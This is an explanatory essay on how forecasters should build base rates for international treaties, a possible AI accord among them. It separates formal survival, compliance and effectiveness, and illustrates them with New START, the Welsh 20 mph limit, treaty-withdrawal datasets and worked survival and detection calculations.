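# Formal survival, compliance and effectiveness as separate outcomes in treaty base rates

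## Three meanings of a treaty's success

A treaty base rate is the share of past treaties of some kind in which a stated outcome occurred. Forecasters use these rates to estimate how a new agreement will fare. The rates are a natural starting point for questions about a future accord on artificial intelligence (AI), which would have few close precedents. Here, "accord" means any agreement between governments, and "treaty" means a legally binding one. Researchers count different outcomes. Some count treaties that stayed in force, some count treaties that the parties obeyed, and some count treaties that changed what the parties did.

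The difference matters even for a question as simple as "will this treaty last?" In February 2021, the US and Russian presidents had just extended New START, the treaty that capped their countries' long-range nuclear weapons, by five years. It formally lasted until its final day, 5 February 2026, but much of it had stopped working three years earlier. *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists' account of the treaty's end, says that President Vladimir Putin announced in early 2023 that Russia was "suspending" its participation. Russia stopped sending the data, notifications and missile telemetry the treaty required, and the United States then withheld its own. Thomas Wright, a former official of the US National Security Council, called what remained a "zombie extension", according to the broadcaster RFE/RL.

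A forecaster who gave "yes" a 90% chance in 2021 would have done well or badly depending on the resolution criterion, the written rule that decides whether a forecast event has happened. The answer "in practice" also depends on which obligations are counted. The US State Department found Russia in noncompliance for breaking its reporting duties, but assessed that it had not exceeded the weapons limits on a large scale. The department's 2024 report said Russia may have exceeded the cap of 1,550 deployed warheads by a small number during parts of that year.

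### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate's reference class is the set of past cases it comes from. Econlib, an economics website, repeats an example from the book *Superforecasting*. Someone guessing whether a particular American family owns a pet should first look up the share of American households that do, about 62%, before considering what is known about the family.

The method is most useful where a case seems to have no precedent. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrates this with a mistake of his own (Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*). In the 1970s he assembled a team to write an Israeli school textbook on judgment and decision making. After a year of work, the members privately estimated how long a finished draft would take, and their answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done. Fox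 said that about 40% had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later. Kahneman regards such a close match as a fluke. He defends the method because a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies, and a forecaster can then adjust for the details of the case. An AI accord would be new in its subject, as the textbook was, but it would also belong to older classes with a record, such as security treaties or agreements between rival powers.

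The story also bears on treaties because the team finished the book but no school ever used it. By the time they finished, the ministry had lost its enthusiasm. Fox's 40% was the rate at which teams failed to finish. Estimating whether pupils would ever read the book required a different rate, which a better choice of comparable teams would not have supplied.

Base rates for political events also need more caution than those for pets. Ryan Beck, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, illustrates this with two examples (Beck, in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*). If 5% of a population has red hair, a person picked at random has a 5% chance of having it. If North Korea had tested an intercontinental missile in 5% of past years, 5% would be a reasonable starting point for next year, but the real chance would depend on political decisions, as it does with treaties. The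 choice of reference class can also change the rate substantially. Beck notes that US inflation had exceeded 5% in 15 of 73 years before the pandemic, but in none of the most recent 30, so a forecaster could have started from 20% or from zero. The logician John Venn observed in 1876 that a narrower class fits the case better, until it contains too few cases to yield a rate. Beck suggests comparing several classes and combining their rates, which assumes that they all measure the same outcome.

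### Survival, compliance and effectiveness

For treaties the candidate outcomes are these:

- Formal survival: the agreement is still legally in force at a given date, whatever its parties do.
- Compliance: a party's behaviour conforms to what the agreement requires.
- Effectiveness: the agreement changed behaviour in the intended direction, compared with what would have happened without it.

Effectiveness thus depends on a counterfactual, meaning what the parties would have done had the agreement not existed.

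A Welsh speed limit with unusually good records can illustrate all three meanings. In September 2023, Wales cut the default limit on restricted roads, mostly streets in built-up areas, from 30 to 20 miles per hour (mph). The rule has survived, though not on every road. The Welsh parliament voted by 51 to 37 against a motion to abolish it (Groves, 2026, *Senedd Members reject Reform bid to scrap 20mph speed limits*), but Wrexham council restored 30 mph on 52 sections of road in 2025 (Clark, 2026, *Declining compliance with 20mph limits in Wales*).

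Drivers' compliance with the 20 mph limit is a separate outcome. Transport for Wales' *Vehicle speed monitoring data* covers 38 sites on main through roads, with about six million vehicles in each monitoring period. In summer 2025, 51.5% of them travelled at or below 24 mph, and only 15.2% at or below 19 mph. The official measure of compliance uses 24 mph because, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR explainer*, that matches the threshold for enforcement in the United Kingdom (Wales currently allows slightly more). The share of drivers who kept to 20 mph therefore lies between 15.2% and 51.5%, and the official figure of about half depends partly on the tolerance.

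The new limit had an effect despite low compliance. The mean speed fell from 28.5 mph before the change to 25.2 mph in summer 2025, and the share of vehicles travelling at 30 mph or more fell from 36.1% to 17.3%. However, 22.6% of vehicles were already travelling at or below 24 mph when the limit was still 30 mph. If traffic in 2023 is a fair guide to what would have happened without the change, the new limit accounts for about 29 percentage points of the 51.5% compliance rate, and the remaining drivers would have kept to 24 mph or less anyway.

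That "if" is the hard part of measuring effectiveness, as the Wrexham roads show. At five monitoring sites where the limit went back up to 30 mph, the mean speed rose from 25.5 mph in July 2025 to 27.9 mph in September. That rise suggests the lower limit had been reducing speeds by 2.4 mph. But the same sites averaged 29.6 mph in summer 2023, and comparing July 2025 with that figure suggests a reduction of 4.1 mph. Transport for Wales warns against generalising from five sites and two weeks of data, and some drivers may not have adjusted yet. Nobody can observe how fast traffic would have moved in Wrexham in 2025 if the 20 mph limit had never been introduced, so each estimate substitutes speeds measured at another time.

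Slower traffic is also distinct from safer roads. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala lists several meanings that writers give to effectiveness, among them solving the underlying problem and changing behaviour in the desired direction (Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*). He prefers the behavioural meaning, because many other things affect whether a problem goes away, and the definition above follows that choice. Welsh collision figures show the difficulty. The Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall* puts collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads in April to June 2026 at 37% below the same quarter of 2023, but collisions have been falling across Great Britain for decades, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to the limit. Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) offers a more informative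 comparison with neighbouring countries. Between mid-2023 and the end of 2024, collisions on such roads fell by 22.5% in Wales and 4.7% in England, and rose by 1.5% in Scotland. This is decent evidence that the limit helped, though Transport for Wales wants at least three years of collision data before anyone draws a robust conclusion.

### Implementation

Governments that join a treaty usually have to take steps at home first. Raustiala calls these steps implementation: passing laws, writing regulations, setting up agencies and enforcing the rules. In the Welsh case, implementation included changing the law and the road signs. It is easy to confuse with compliance because both involve a government acting on its promises, but a government can put up every sign while half the traffic still travels above 24 mph.

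Compliance can also occur without implementation. Raustiala writes that for most of their history, the international whaling agreements set total quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch, so whalers complied almost perfectly without changing what they did. After the Soviet Union broke up, several of its successor states came into full compliance with environmental treaties because their economies had collapsed and pollution fell along with output. Raustiala expected the violations to return once the factories recovered. Compliance measured in those years would have been complete, even though the treaties had no effect.

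The forecasting question "Will the parties pass laws to carry out the accord?" is about implementation. A high rate of such laws in the past is some evidence about later compliance, but it is not the base rate for compliance.

### Where the distinction came from

The standard definition of compliance comes from the political scientist Oran Young's *Compliance and Public Authority* (1979). As quoted in *Compliance with International Agreements*, Simmons's 1998 review of the field, compliance occurs when a subject's actual behaviour conforms to prescribed behaviour, and violation occurs when actual behaviour "departs significantly" from prescribed behaviour. The word "significantly" allows for small departures, as the Welsh measure does for a driver at 23 mph. Behaviour that conforms counts as compliance under this definition, whatever the reason for it.

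In a footnote to *On compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes distinguished compliance with a treaty from the effectiveness of the treaty regime. In their whaling example, the parties kept to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. They still thought compliance was worth studying in its own right, and that it could serve as a "first approximation" for effectiveness, since governments ordinarily design treaties to bring about behaviour that helps with the problem being addressed.

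Raustiala made the footnote's point central and rejected the approximation. Governments negotiate the rules that bind them and can choose rules they already meet, so high compliance may be a sign that a treaty does very little. Simmons allows that compliance may be necessary for effectiveness, though not sufficient, but Raustiala holds that a demanding rule can work even when most of those subject to it fall short. Raustiala cites Los Angeles, which never met the federal ozone standard. In the late 1980s the city could exceed the standard on 180 days a year, and by 1999 the estimate was under 60. Raustiala has the stronger argument here, and the Welsh speeds fit the same pattern. A forecaster therefore cannot treat a compliance rate as a substitute for effectiveness or as an upper limit on it.

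### What each outcome takes to measure

The outcomes differ in what a researcher counts and in the evidence the count needs. New START again serves as the example.

| Outcome | Unit | Evidence | New START, 2021 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal survival | A treaty, or one state's membership of it, at a given date | A legal record of entry into force, withdrawal or expiry | In force until 5 February 2026 |
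| Compliance | One party's conduct under one obligation over a period | Observed conduct, set against the rule | Russia broke its reporting duties from 2023 and roughly kept the warhead limit |
| Effectiveness | The difference the agreement made to conduct | Observed conduct, set against a counterfactual | Uncertain |

The last cell is uncertain even though both arsenals shrank over the treaty's fifteen years. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the cuts to both the treaty's limits and each country's own modernisation plans, but does not say how much each contributed. It also estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if the two countries loaded every missile and bomber to capacity. That estimate measures capacity, and judging the treaty's effect also requires a judgment about what the countries would have done without it.

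Legal records are by far the easiest of these kinds of evidence to collect. Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires states to register their treaties, and the UN publishes the register. The political scientist Averell Schmidt used it to compile every recorded ratification and withdrawal for 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010 (Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*). The data contain 74,255 ratifications and 1,430 withdrawals, or about one withdrawal for every 52 ratifications. Compiling them was a large task, but each entry is a dated public act, so two researchers who consult the register should get much the same number.

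There is no comparable list for compliance. Simmons points out that a compliance rate needs a denominator, and it is far from clear what that would be. Presumably it would count every occasion on which a state might have broken a rule, including those when nothing happened. Chayes and Chayes go further and say that the general level of compliance with international agreements cannot be verified empirically. States also hide their conduct. Raustiala mentions evidence that the Soviet Union systematically falsified its whale catch figures to appear within the quotas, so the near-perfect record of the whaling agreements was partly false.

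Studies of effectiveness are even rarer, because each one has to estimate what would have happened without the treaty. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Steven Hoffman of York University describes leading a ten-year effort to gather these studies. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties' impact, although more than 250,000 treaties exist.

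A forecaster looking for a treaty base rate will therefore mostly find counts of survival and withdrawal. Schmidt notes that the register does not capture states that stop complying but never submit a notice of withdrawal. Russia, for example, suspended its participation in New START in 2023 but never formally withdrew, so a count of withdrawals would not include it.

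## How formal survival is counted

### How a treaty ends in law

Anyone counting how many treaties survived first has to decide which legal events count as endings. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 contains the basic rules. A treaty can end in whatever way its own text provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. A treaty with a fixed term expires when the term runs out, as New START did. A treaty also ends when all its parties conclude a later one intended to replace it. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer notes in *Terminating Treaties* (2012) that treaties can also end in other ways, for example when the parties have performed every obligation or, rarely, when the treaty has fallen into disuse.

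Exit, the departure of one party, ends a treaty that has only two. A multilateral treaty normally stays in force for the remaining parties. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, this holds however many leave, unless the text sets a minimum number of parties. The Convention on the Political Rights of Women, for instance, lapses if exits leave it with fewer than six. A treaty may also depend on particular states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until certain states have joined, and Helfer cites the view that the treaty would presumably end if one of them later left.

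A notice of withdrawal can also fail. Under the Vienna Convention, the parties to a treaty with no exit clause cannot leave unless they intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no such clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no party could leave, and the UN Secretary-General considered that North Korea needed the consent of all other parties. A state that stops performing its obligations after an invalid notice remains a party, possibly in breach, and a count of formal survival would not record an ending.

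### Hazards and unfinished records

The hazard is the chance that an agreement or membership ends in a given year, if it has lasted until then. A survival curve plots the share still in force after one year, two years and so on. Each point is the product of the chances of surviving each year so far. If the hazard is *h* in every year, the chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. A treaty with a hazard of 2% a year has about an 82% chance (0.98^10) of lasting ten years.

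Real hazards vary from year to year, sometimes because of how a treaty is drafted. Most conventions that the International Labour Organization (ILO) has adopted since 1933 allow exit only during a one-year window that recurs about every ten years, according to *Content of final provisions*, a guide from the ILO's training centre (ITCILO). A five-year record that fell between two windows would contain no exits, so it would be a poor guide to the year when the next window opened.

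Many treaties in a typical dataset have not ended, so their total duration is unknown. But a treaty that began in 2005 and was still in force when the data stopped in 2014 had lasted at least nine years. Statisticians call such a record censored. They include the treaty in the calculation for every year they observe it and drop it afterwards.

Suppose a researcher has 100 treaties, and ten end in their first year. Of the other 90, 40 are so recent that the data cover only one year. The researcher can follow the remaining 50 into a second year, and five of them end. The chance of survival is 0.90 in each year, so two-year survival is 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%. Counting 15 endings among 100 treaties would give 85%, which would be right only if all 40 recent treaties survived a second year. Leaving those 40 out would give 75%, which is too low because it excludes their first year of survival.

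### The unit of the question

The answer also depends on whether the forecaster is asking about a party or about the treaty. Take a treaty with 100 parties, each with an exit hazard of 0.1% a year, and look ten years ahead:

- A given party is still a member with probability 0.999^10, or about 0.99.
- All 100 are still members with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37. The exponent is 100 parties times ten years.
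- The treaty itself is almost certainly still in force.

If a treaty has 100 parties and each has a 0.1% chance of leaving in any year, on average about one will have left after ten years. If the text requires at least six parties for the treaty to stay in force, 95 would have to leave before exits alone could end it. The parties could still agree to terminate or replace the treaty, and the exit rate does not include that risk. In a treaty with only two parties, any exit ends the treaty, so the chance that it survives exits for ten years is the same as the chance that neither party leaves, 0.999^20 or about 0.98.

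An annual hazard of 0.1% is roughly right for multilateral treaties. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Helfer divided the number of exits in each five-year period since 1945 by the total number of ratifications up to the end of that period. In ten of the twelve periods the result was between 0.5% and 1.3%, or very roughly 0.1% to 0.3% a year.

The 0.37 figure is calculated as if each party decides independently, which is doubtful because one exit can prompt others. Schmidt counted 572 unilateral exits, in which one state left while others remained bound, and only 222 of them were the first exit from their treaty. If exits cluster, the same average hazard implies a higher than 37% chance that nobody leaves and a higher chance that many do.

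### What the treaty counts include

Schmidt's 572 exits amount to 0.77% of the 74,255 ratifications between 1945 and 2010. This is a cumulative share rather than an annual rate, and the time states had to leave ranged from more than sixty years for those that ratified in 1946 to about one year for those that ratified in 2009. If the average ratification had been in place for 25 years, 0.77% would correspond to about 0.03% a year, and a forecaster who used 0.77% as a yearly hazard would overstate the risk by a factor of about 25.

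The number of exits depends heavily on the coding rules. Schmidt began with 3,116 acts of withdrawal in the UN register, covering treaties concluded between 1873 and 2019. Keeping only acts by states between 1945 and 2010 left 1,430. Schmidt then removed 858 that were cooperative, meaning they did not leave other parties bound by obligations the departing state had escaped. For example, the members of the Warsaw Pact ended it together in 1991. When Greece joined the European Economic Community in 1981, it withdrew from several economic treaties to which the Community already belonged. A state that ratifies the ILO's Convention 138, on the minimum age for employment, automatically leaves nine older agreements. Without the filter, this update to the state's commitments would count as nine exits.

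Differences like these help explain why Bree Bang-Jensen's University of Washington thesis, *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, identifies over 4,800 withdrawals, more than eight times Schmidt's 572. The thesis covers all publicly registered treaties from 1919 to 2019 and counts withdrawals in general, so Schmidt's unfiltered total of 3,116 is the fairer comparison. The remaining gap probably reflects which treaties and acts each researcher included. For instance, Schmidt leaves out treaties between two states, and a count of all registered treaties could contain many of them.

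The thesis also reports that the states most prone to leaving treaties are often those most invested in international cooperation, such as Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. This suggests that many withdrawals are routine replacements or departures from outdated rules rather than rejections of cooperation. Bang-Jensen finds, for example, that states with strong women's and workers' rights were more likely to leave early ILO conventions that restricted women's work in the name of protection.

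Helfer reported 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, and 32,021 ratifications. The number of exits is close to Schmidt's 1,430, but the number of ratifications is less than half of Schmidt's. Schmidt's category of ratification also includes accession, acceptance, succession and entry into force, which may explain part of the difference. The share of ratifications that end in withdrawal is therefore 1.9% using Schmidt's figures and 4.8% using Helfer's.

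Counting treaties instead of ratifications changes the result again. Helfer found that 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5%, had lost at least one party. The share was 14% among treaties from the first five years after the war. Helfer suggests that states may be abandoning outdated agreements, but part of the gap exists because older treaties had more time to lose a party, from more than fifty years for the oldest to hardly any for the newest.

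Exit rates also differ by subject. Of the 222 first exits in Schmidt's data, nine were from the 244 security treaties and 77 were from the 396 human rights treaties. Security treaties look stable on this measure, but nine cases are few, and the register probably omits the most hostile departures. Only two of the 222 first exits broke the treaty's own rules on notice, and Schmidt suspects that states are more likely to register a departure when they follow the rules.

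### Organizations

International organizations are easier to track than treaties because they have members, offices and regular meetings. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) examined 561 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. The Correlates of War project, which maintains widely used data on international politics, lists 528 organizations founded in the same years, of which 178 (34%) had ceased to exist.

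A different rule about replacement lowers the figure further. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, used a newer version of the Correlates of War list and counted an organization as alive if another had replaced or absorbed it, as the World Trade Organization replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1995. By this rule, 136 of the 532 organizations had died, or 26%. Replacement is an ending if the forecaster asks about a particular legal body, but arguably not if the forecaster asks whether governments will still be cooperating on the subject.

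All of these percentages accumulate over long periods. The same 136 deaths amount to only 0.7 per 100 organization-years, counting one for each year an organization existed. If that rate were constant, 93% of organizations would survive any given decade. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that security organizations have above-average mortality and that states tend not to replace them, whereas states often replace technical bodies with similar ones.

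Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also tested whether member withdrawals lead to the death of organizations, using a survival model that treats organizations still alive at the end of 2014 as censored. On average, a withdrawal did not significantly raise an organization's risk of death the following year. Only 7% of the organizations that died had ever had a member withdraw. The League of Nations was one of them, and had shrunk from 58 members to 23 by the time it dissolved in 1946.

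The departure of a founding member was more serious, with an estimated hazard of death about five times as high in the following year (95% range roughly 1.4 to 20 times). The departure of an economically powerful member appeared to protect the organization, but the estimated effect is so extreme that probably no organization in the sample died in the year after such a departure. Because deaths are rare in any single year, this is weak evidence for a benefit.

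Here is how the main counts compare:

| Source | Endings counted | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | 572 unilateral exits | 74,255 ratifications | 0.77% |
| Schmidt | 1,430 withdrawals | 74,255 ratifications | 1.9% |
| Helfer | 1,547 exits | 32,021 ratifications | 4.8% |
| Helfer | 191 treaties that lost a party | 5,416 treaties | 3.5% |
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 218 deaths | 561 organizations | 39% |
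| Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | 136 deaths, excluding replacements | 532 organizations | 26% |
| Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | The same 136 deaths | All organization-years | 0.7% |

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe their Exit Dataset on the political science site Good Authority. It covers 534 organizations and contains 488 cases between 1914 and 2022, of which 387 were withdrawals and 101 were suspensions. Only the withdrawals count as a party's own departure, because in a suspension the other members remove a state's rights. About half of the states that withdrew later returned, so a state that leaves this year may be a member again in ten years. An updated chart through 2026 shows no escalation in exits over the past 10 to 15 years.

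The number of exits counted depends heavily on how an organization is defined. On 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump said that the United States would withdraw from 66 international institutions. Only six of them meet the dataset's criteria for a formal intergovernmental organization: at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat. Adding all 66 to the dataset would therefore overstate the number of exits by a factor of eleven. Six is still a large number by past standards, since the United States had previously withdrawn from 18 such organizations, and never from more than two in one year.

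Counts of formal survival also depend on the date assigned to a withdrawal. Schmidt records a withdrawal in the year a state announces it, as do von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, because that is when other governments can react. A state usually remains a legal member until a notice period ends, often a year or more later. A resolution criterion should therefore specify whether an announcement counts as withdrawal.

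### Time in force as a measure of reliability

Some researchers use formal survival to measure something else. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Julian Nyarko examined whether two ways in which the United States makes binding international agreements lead to different outcomes in practice. Under American law, a "treaty" needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. An executive agreement needs either a simple majority in both houses of Congress or prior authorization from Congress, though on some subjects it needs no congressional approval. Both are treaties under international law, and many scholars consider them interchangeable.

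Nyarko chose reliability as his outcome and measured it by how long an agreement stayed in force. He took this approach from the existing literature and linked it to an argument about commitment. The argument is that a president must spend political effort to get a treaty through the Senate, so choosing that route shows that the president takes the promise seriously, and other governments can trust it more. Agreements made as treaties should therefore last longer. He tested this prediction on all 7,966 treaties and executive agreements reported in the *Treaties in Force* series from 1982 to 2012. Treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after he controlled for other features that could affect durability.

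Time in force is a reasonable measure of reliability when governments that no longer want to perform an agreement leave it rather than stay in and cheat. The agreement must also demand something. The whaling quotas that matched what the industry already wanted could have stayed in force for decades without testing anyone's reliability. Finally, an early ending must be a sign of unreliability. Two governments that agree to run a three-year research project and complete it have kept their promise, but by time in force their agreement looks less reliable than a 1950 extradition treaty that both sides ignore.

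Nyarko's finding that treaties are more reliable than executive agreements could still be right despite some of these problems. If completed projects and hidden breaches are about equally common in both groups once the controls are in place, they should affect both groups alike. The finding would be less secure if presidents used executive agreements mainly for short projects and the controls did not fully capture that. It is harder to forecast how often governments keep their promises, because errors common to both groups do not cancel out in that estimate.

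### Different kinds of ending

One way to improve on time in force is to record how each agreement ended. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, did this for 304 military alliances between pairs of states, signed between 1816 and 1989:

- 34% ended in violation.
- 25% ended when the parties renegotiated and replaced the alliance with a new agreement.
- 16% had fulfilled their purpose, and the parties let them end on schedule.
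- 11% ended because an outside power conquered a member.

The remaining 14% presumably had not ended when the data stopped. Counting every ending as a failure gives a failure rate of 86%, while counting only violations gives 34%. The 16% that served their purpose and then expired would count as successes under most definitions, although none of them survived. Whether allies kept their promises when war came is a separate question of compliance.

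Leeds and Savun also had a statistical reason for separating the types of ending. They expected different causes to produce different endings, and their results supported this. Alliances were more likely to end early when a member's power or political system had changed, when outside threats had changed, or when a member had formed a new alliance elsewhere. But democracies appeared less likely to end an alliance by violating it, and alliances with a fixed term were more open to renegotiation. A model that combined all endings into one category would obscure these differences.

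Competing-risks analysis gives each kind of ending its own hazard. Suppose an alliance has a 2% chance each year of ending in violation, a 1.5% chance of renegotiation and a 1% chance of planned expiry. The total hazard is 4.5%, so about 63% of such alliances last ten years. About 16% end in violation within that time. Using the violation hazard alone would give 18%, which is slightly too high because some alliances end in other ways before they are violated. A simple survival curve would give a forecaster 37%, which is much higher because it counts alliances that end for any reason.

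Even correctly coded endings do not identify agreements that continue in name only. The political scientist Julia Gray calls some international organizations "zombies". In a 2018 study cited by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, Gray showed that many continue to exist after they stop delivering major gains for their members. In a 2025 article on Good Authority, Gray extended the idea to treaties that remain in place while governments act as if they did not. Under the Correlates of War criteria, an organization needs three member states, a secretariat with a headquarters and a plenary meeting at least once every ten years, so one that does little beyond holding that meeting still counts as alive.

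## How compliance is judged

A treaty register can show that a state is still a party, but finding out whether the state does what it promised requires investigation. To calculate a compliance rate, a researcher chooses an obligation, sets a threshold for breaking it, observes what the parties did, decides whose ruling to accept in doubtful cases, and adds up the results over parties and years. Two careful researchers can make different choices at each step and report very different rates for the same treaty.

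### From conduct to a ruling

Most treaties contain several obligations, and parties may keep one far better than another, so whether they comply can depend on which obligation is examined. Chayes and Chayes give the example of oil pollution from tankers. A 1954 treaty and its later revisions limited how much oil a ship could discharge with its ballast water. It was hard to check what captains did at sea, and stricter limits brought only modest improvement. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, so that oil and ballast water never mix. Shipping authorities can easily check for the tanks, and compliance with this rule came close to 100%.

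A compliance verdict can also depend on where the researcher sets the threshold. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 required the United States and the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars "along the periphery" of their territory, but gave no distance. The Soviet Union built some radars as far as 400 km from the border, which was arguably within the rule. It then built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, 700 km from the nearest border, and eventually admitted that this was a breach. A researcher who draws the line at 500 km would count only Krasnoyarsk as a violation, while one who draws it at 300 km would also count some of the earlier radars.

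Observers may also lack the facts they need to judge compliance. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration tested parts of a space-based missile defence while saying it was complying with the ABM Treaty's ban on testing "components". A Pentagon legal unit reviewed each test under classified rules and concluded that the device could not have worked as a component, usually because of limits on its power or other design features that outsiders could not necessarily detect. Chayes and Chayes think the unit applied its rules conscientiously, but doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

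International law rarely provides a court that every party must obey, so governments often judge each other's compliance. American presidents sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet arms control violations, and Chayes and Chayes consider all of them contestable except the Krasnoyarsk radar. A dataset based on those lists would show much lower Soviet compliance than one that counted only breaches both sides admitted.

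One way around this is to count only whether states obey the rulings of courts and similar bodies, which Simmons, following the legal scholar Roger Fisher, calls second-order compliance. Researchers can count rulings, and a ruling often states precisely what the losing side must do. But governments unwilling to make concessions tend to stay away from courts, so the compliance rate for rulings probably overstates how well states keep their treaties in general. In *The Concept of Compliance as a Function of Competing Conceptions of International Law* (1998), the legal scholar Benedict Kingsbury disputes the common assumption that researchers share one concept of compliance, namely conformity with legal rules. If he is right, two researchers could agree on all the facts of a case and still code it differently.

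### One treaty, several rates

Even when every ruling is settled, the compliance rate depends on how the researcher adds them up. A hypothetical treaty has 20 parties and five obligations, one of which is a limit on weapons. Over ten years, the parties have 1,000 occasions to keep or break an obligation (20 × 5 × 10). Eight parties each fail to file an annual report in five of the years, and a ninth exceeds the weapons limit in two, for a total of 42 breaches.

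| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No party ever violated | 42 breaches | False |
| Parties with a clean record for ten years | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Parties in full compliance in an average year | 158 of 200 party-years | 79% |
| Parties that always kept the weapons limit | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| Obligations met | 958 of 1,000 | 95.8% |

A small majority of parties here comply throughout the decade, and a large majority comply in a typical year, so "most parties comply" could describe either result. "Most obligations are met" sounds similar but refers to a different figure, nearly 96%. None of these figures reflects how serious a breach was, even though the one party that exceeded the weapons limit might own half the weapons.

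The strictest measure, that no party ever violated the treaty, also becomes harder to meet as a treaty gains parties or ages. If each of 20 parties has a 98% chance of complying fully in a given year, independently across parties and years, the chance that all of them comply for ten years is 0.98^200, or about 2%. A base rate using this measure would make large, old treaties look worse than small, recent ones even if their members behaved identically.

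Chayes and Chayes use Iraq to illustrate the problem of measuring compliance. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey or Jordan, so it respected two of these four borders if we count by neighbour. Its record would look much better if we counted each border in each year, because most years passed without an invasion. The legal scholar Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. Chayes and Chayes note that people often repeat this remark but that, as far as they know, no one has supplied evidence for it. It is easy to produce a high compliance rate by including enough occasions when nobody was tempted to break the rule.

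### Why states fall short

Chayes and Chayes believe that governments seldom break treaties on purpose, and that most apparent breaches come from ambiguity, lack of capacity or delay. Their example of ambiguity is a trade agreement that prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection, US officials arranged for Japanese producers to limit their own sales "voluntarily". Whether that broke the agreement is debatable.

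Lack of capacity explains many failures to report. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their yearly consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals it controls. The great majority of the others were developing countries, and an expert group concluded that they mostly could not comply without technical help. Measuring compliance too early can also mislead. The START agreement gave the nuclear powers seven years to make their reductions, so a researcher who compared their arsenals with the final limits in the second year could have mistaken a party on schedule for a violator.

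Chayes and Chayes compare these explanations to defences in a lawsuit. If the other parties to the treaty accept the explanation, there has, strictly speaking, been no violation. A researcher who counts every departure from the text will therefore find more violations than one who leaves out the departures that other governments have excused.

This approach is known as the managerial view, because it relies on negotiation, assistance and positive incentives more than punishment. It also replaces strict compliance with an "acceptable" level. Chayes and Chayes compare this to American highways, where average speeds are perhaps ten miles per hour above the limit and the police are content to keep speeding within bounds. The acceptable level varies with the treaty and the occasion. Although the Krasnoyarsk radar clearly breached the ABM Treaty, the United States never seriously considered leaving,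 because the radar did not threaten the central bargain against deploying missile defences. By contrast, when the members of the endangered species convention banned the ivory trade in 1989, several governments pressed Japan not to use its legal right to opt out, because a major buyer's absence could have wrecked the ban.

Treating compliance as adequate when a treaty's parties accept it is realistic about how governments behave, but it is hard to turn into a base rate because the parties decide what is acceptable through politics and can change their minds. Inferring that compliance was acceptable because the treaty lasted would only measure formal survival again. A resolution criterion needs a threshold written down beforehand.

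Critics from the enforcement school, including the political scientist George Downs, reply that management is not always enough. As Simmons summarises their argument, states need some form of enforcement when an agreement requires them to do something burdensome or give up something they badly want. These critics also suspect that much of the good compliance record of unenforced treaties comes from shallow ones, which require little.

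States can enforce a treaty without a court. In *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (2010), Simmons describes "self-enforcing" agreements, in which each party complies because the others would otherwise withdraw the benefits, or because breaking its promise would damage its reputation. A treaty with no formal penalties may still depend on these threats, so the absence of penalties is weak evidence that states comply willingly.

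Some of Chayes and Chayes's own examples support the critics. After years of fruitless appeals, Japan joined a temporary halt to whaling when the United States threatened trade sanctions. The managerial view is most convincing for reporting and other duties that need money and trained officials, and less so where a capable government would gain a lot by cheating. A forecaster should therefore be wary of using compliance with reporting duties to predict whether a great power will respect a limit it has come to resent.

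The claim that deliberate violations are rare is also open to doubt, because Chayes and Chayes base it largely on general familiarity with foreign affairs, and people are familiar only with violations that came to light. Governments have much more reason to hide deliberate cheating than a late report, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme.

### Correcting for detection

Missed violations can make compliance look higher than it is. Suppose a treaty has 1,000 parties (an unrealistic number chosen to keep the counts whole), and 300 of them violate it. Monitors catch 40% of the violators, or 120 parties. They also wrongly accuse 2% of the 700 compliant parties, which adds 14. The records then list 134 violators, or 13.4% of the parties, so compliance appears to be 86.6% when it is 70%.

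In general, the observed rate is the true rate × detection, plus (1 − the true rate) × the false accusation rate. Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (observed − false) / (detection − false)

Here, (0.134 − 0.02) / (0.40 − 0.02) = 0.30, which recovers the 30% that actually violated. The formula works only if violators are more likely to be accused than compliant parties.

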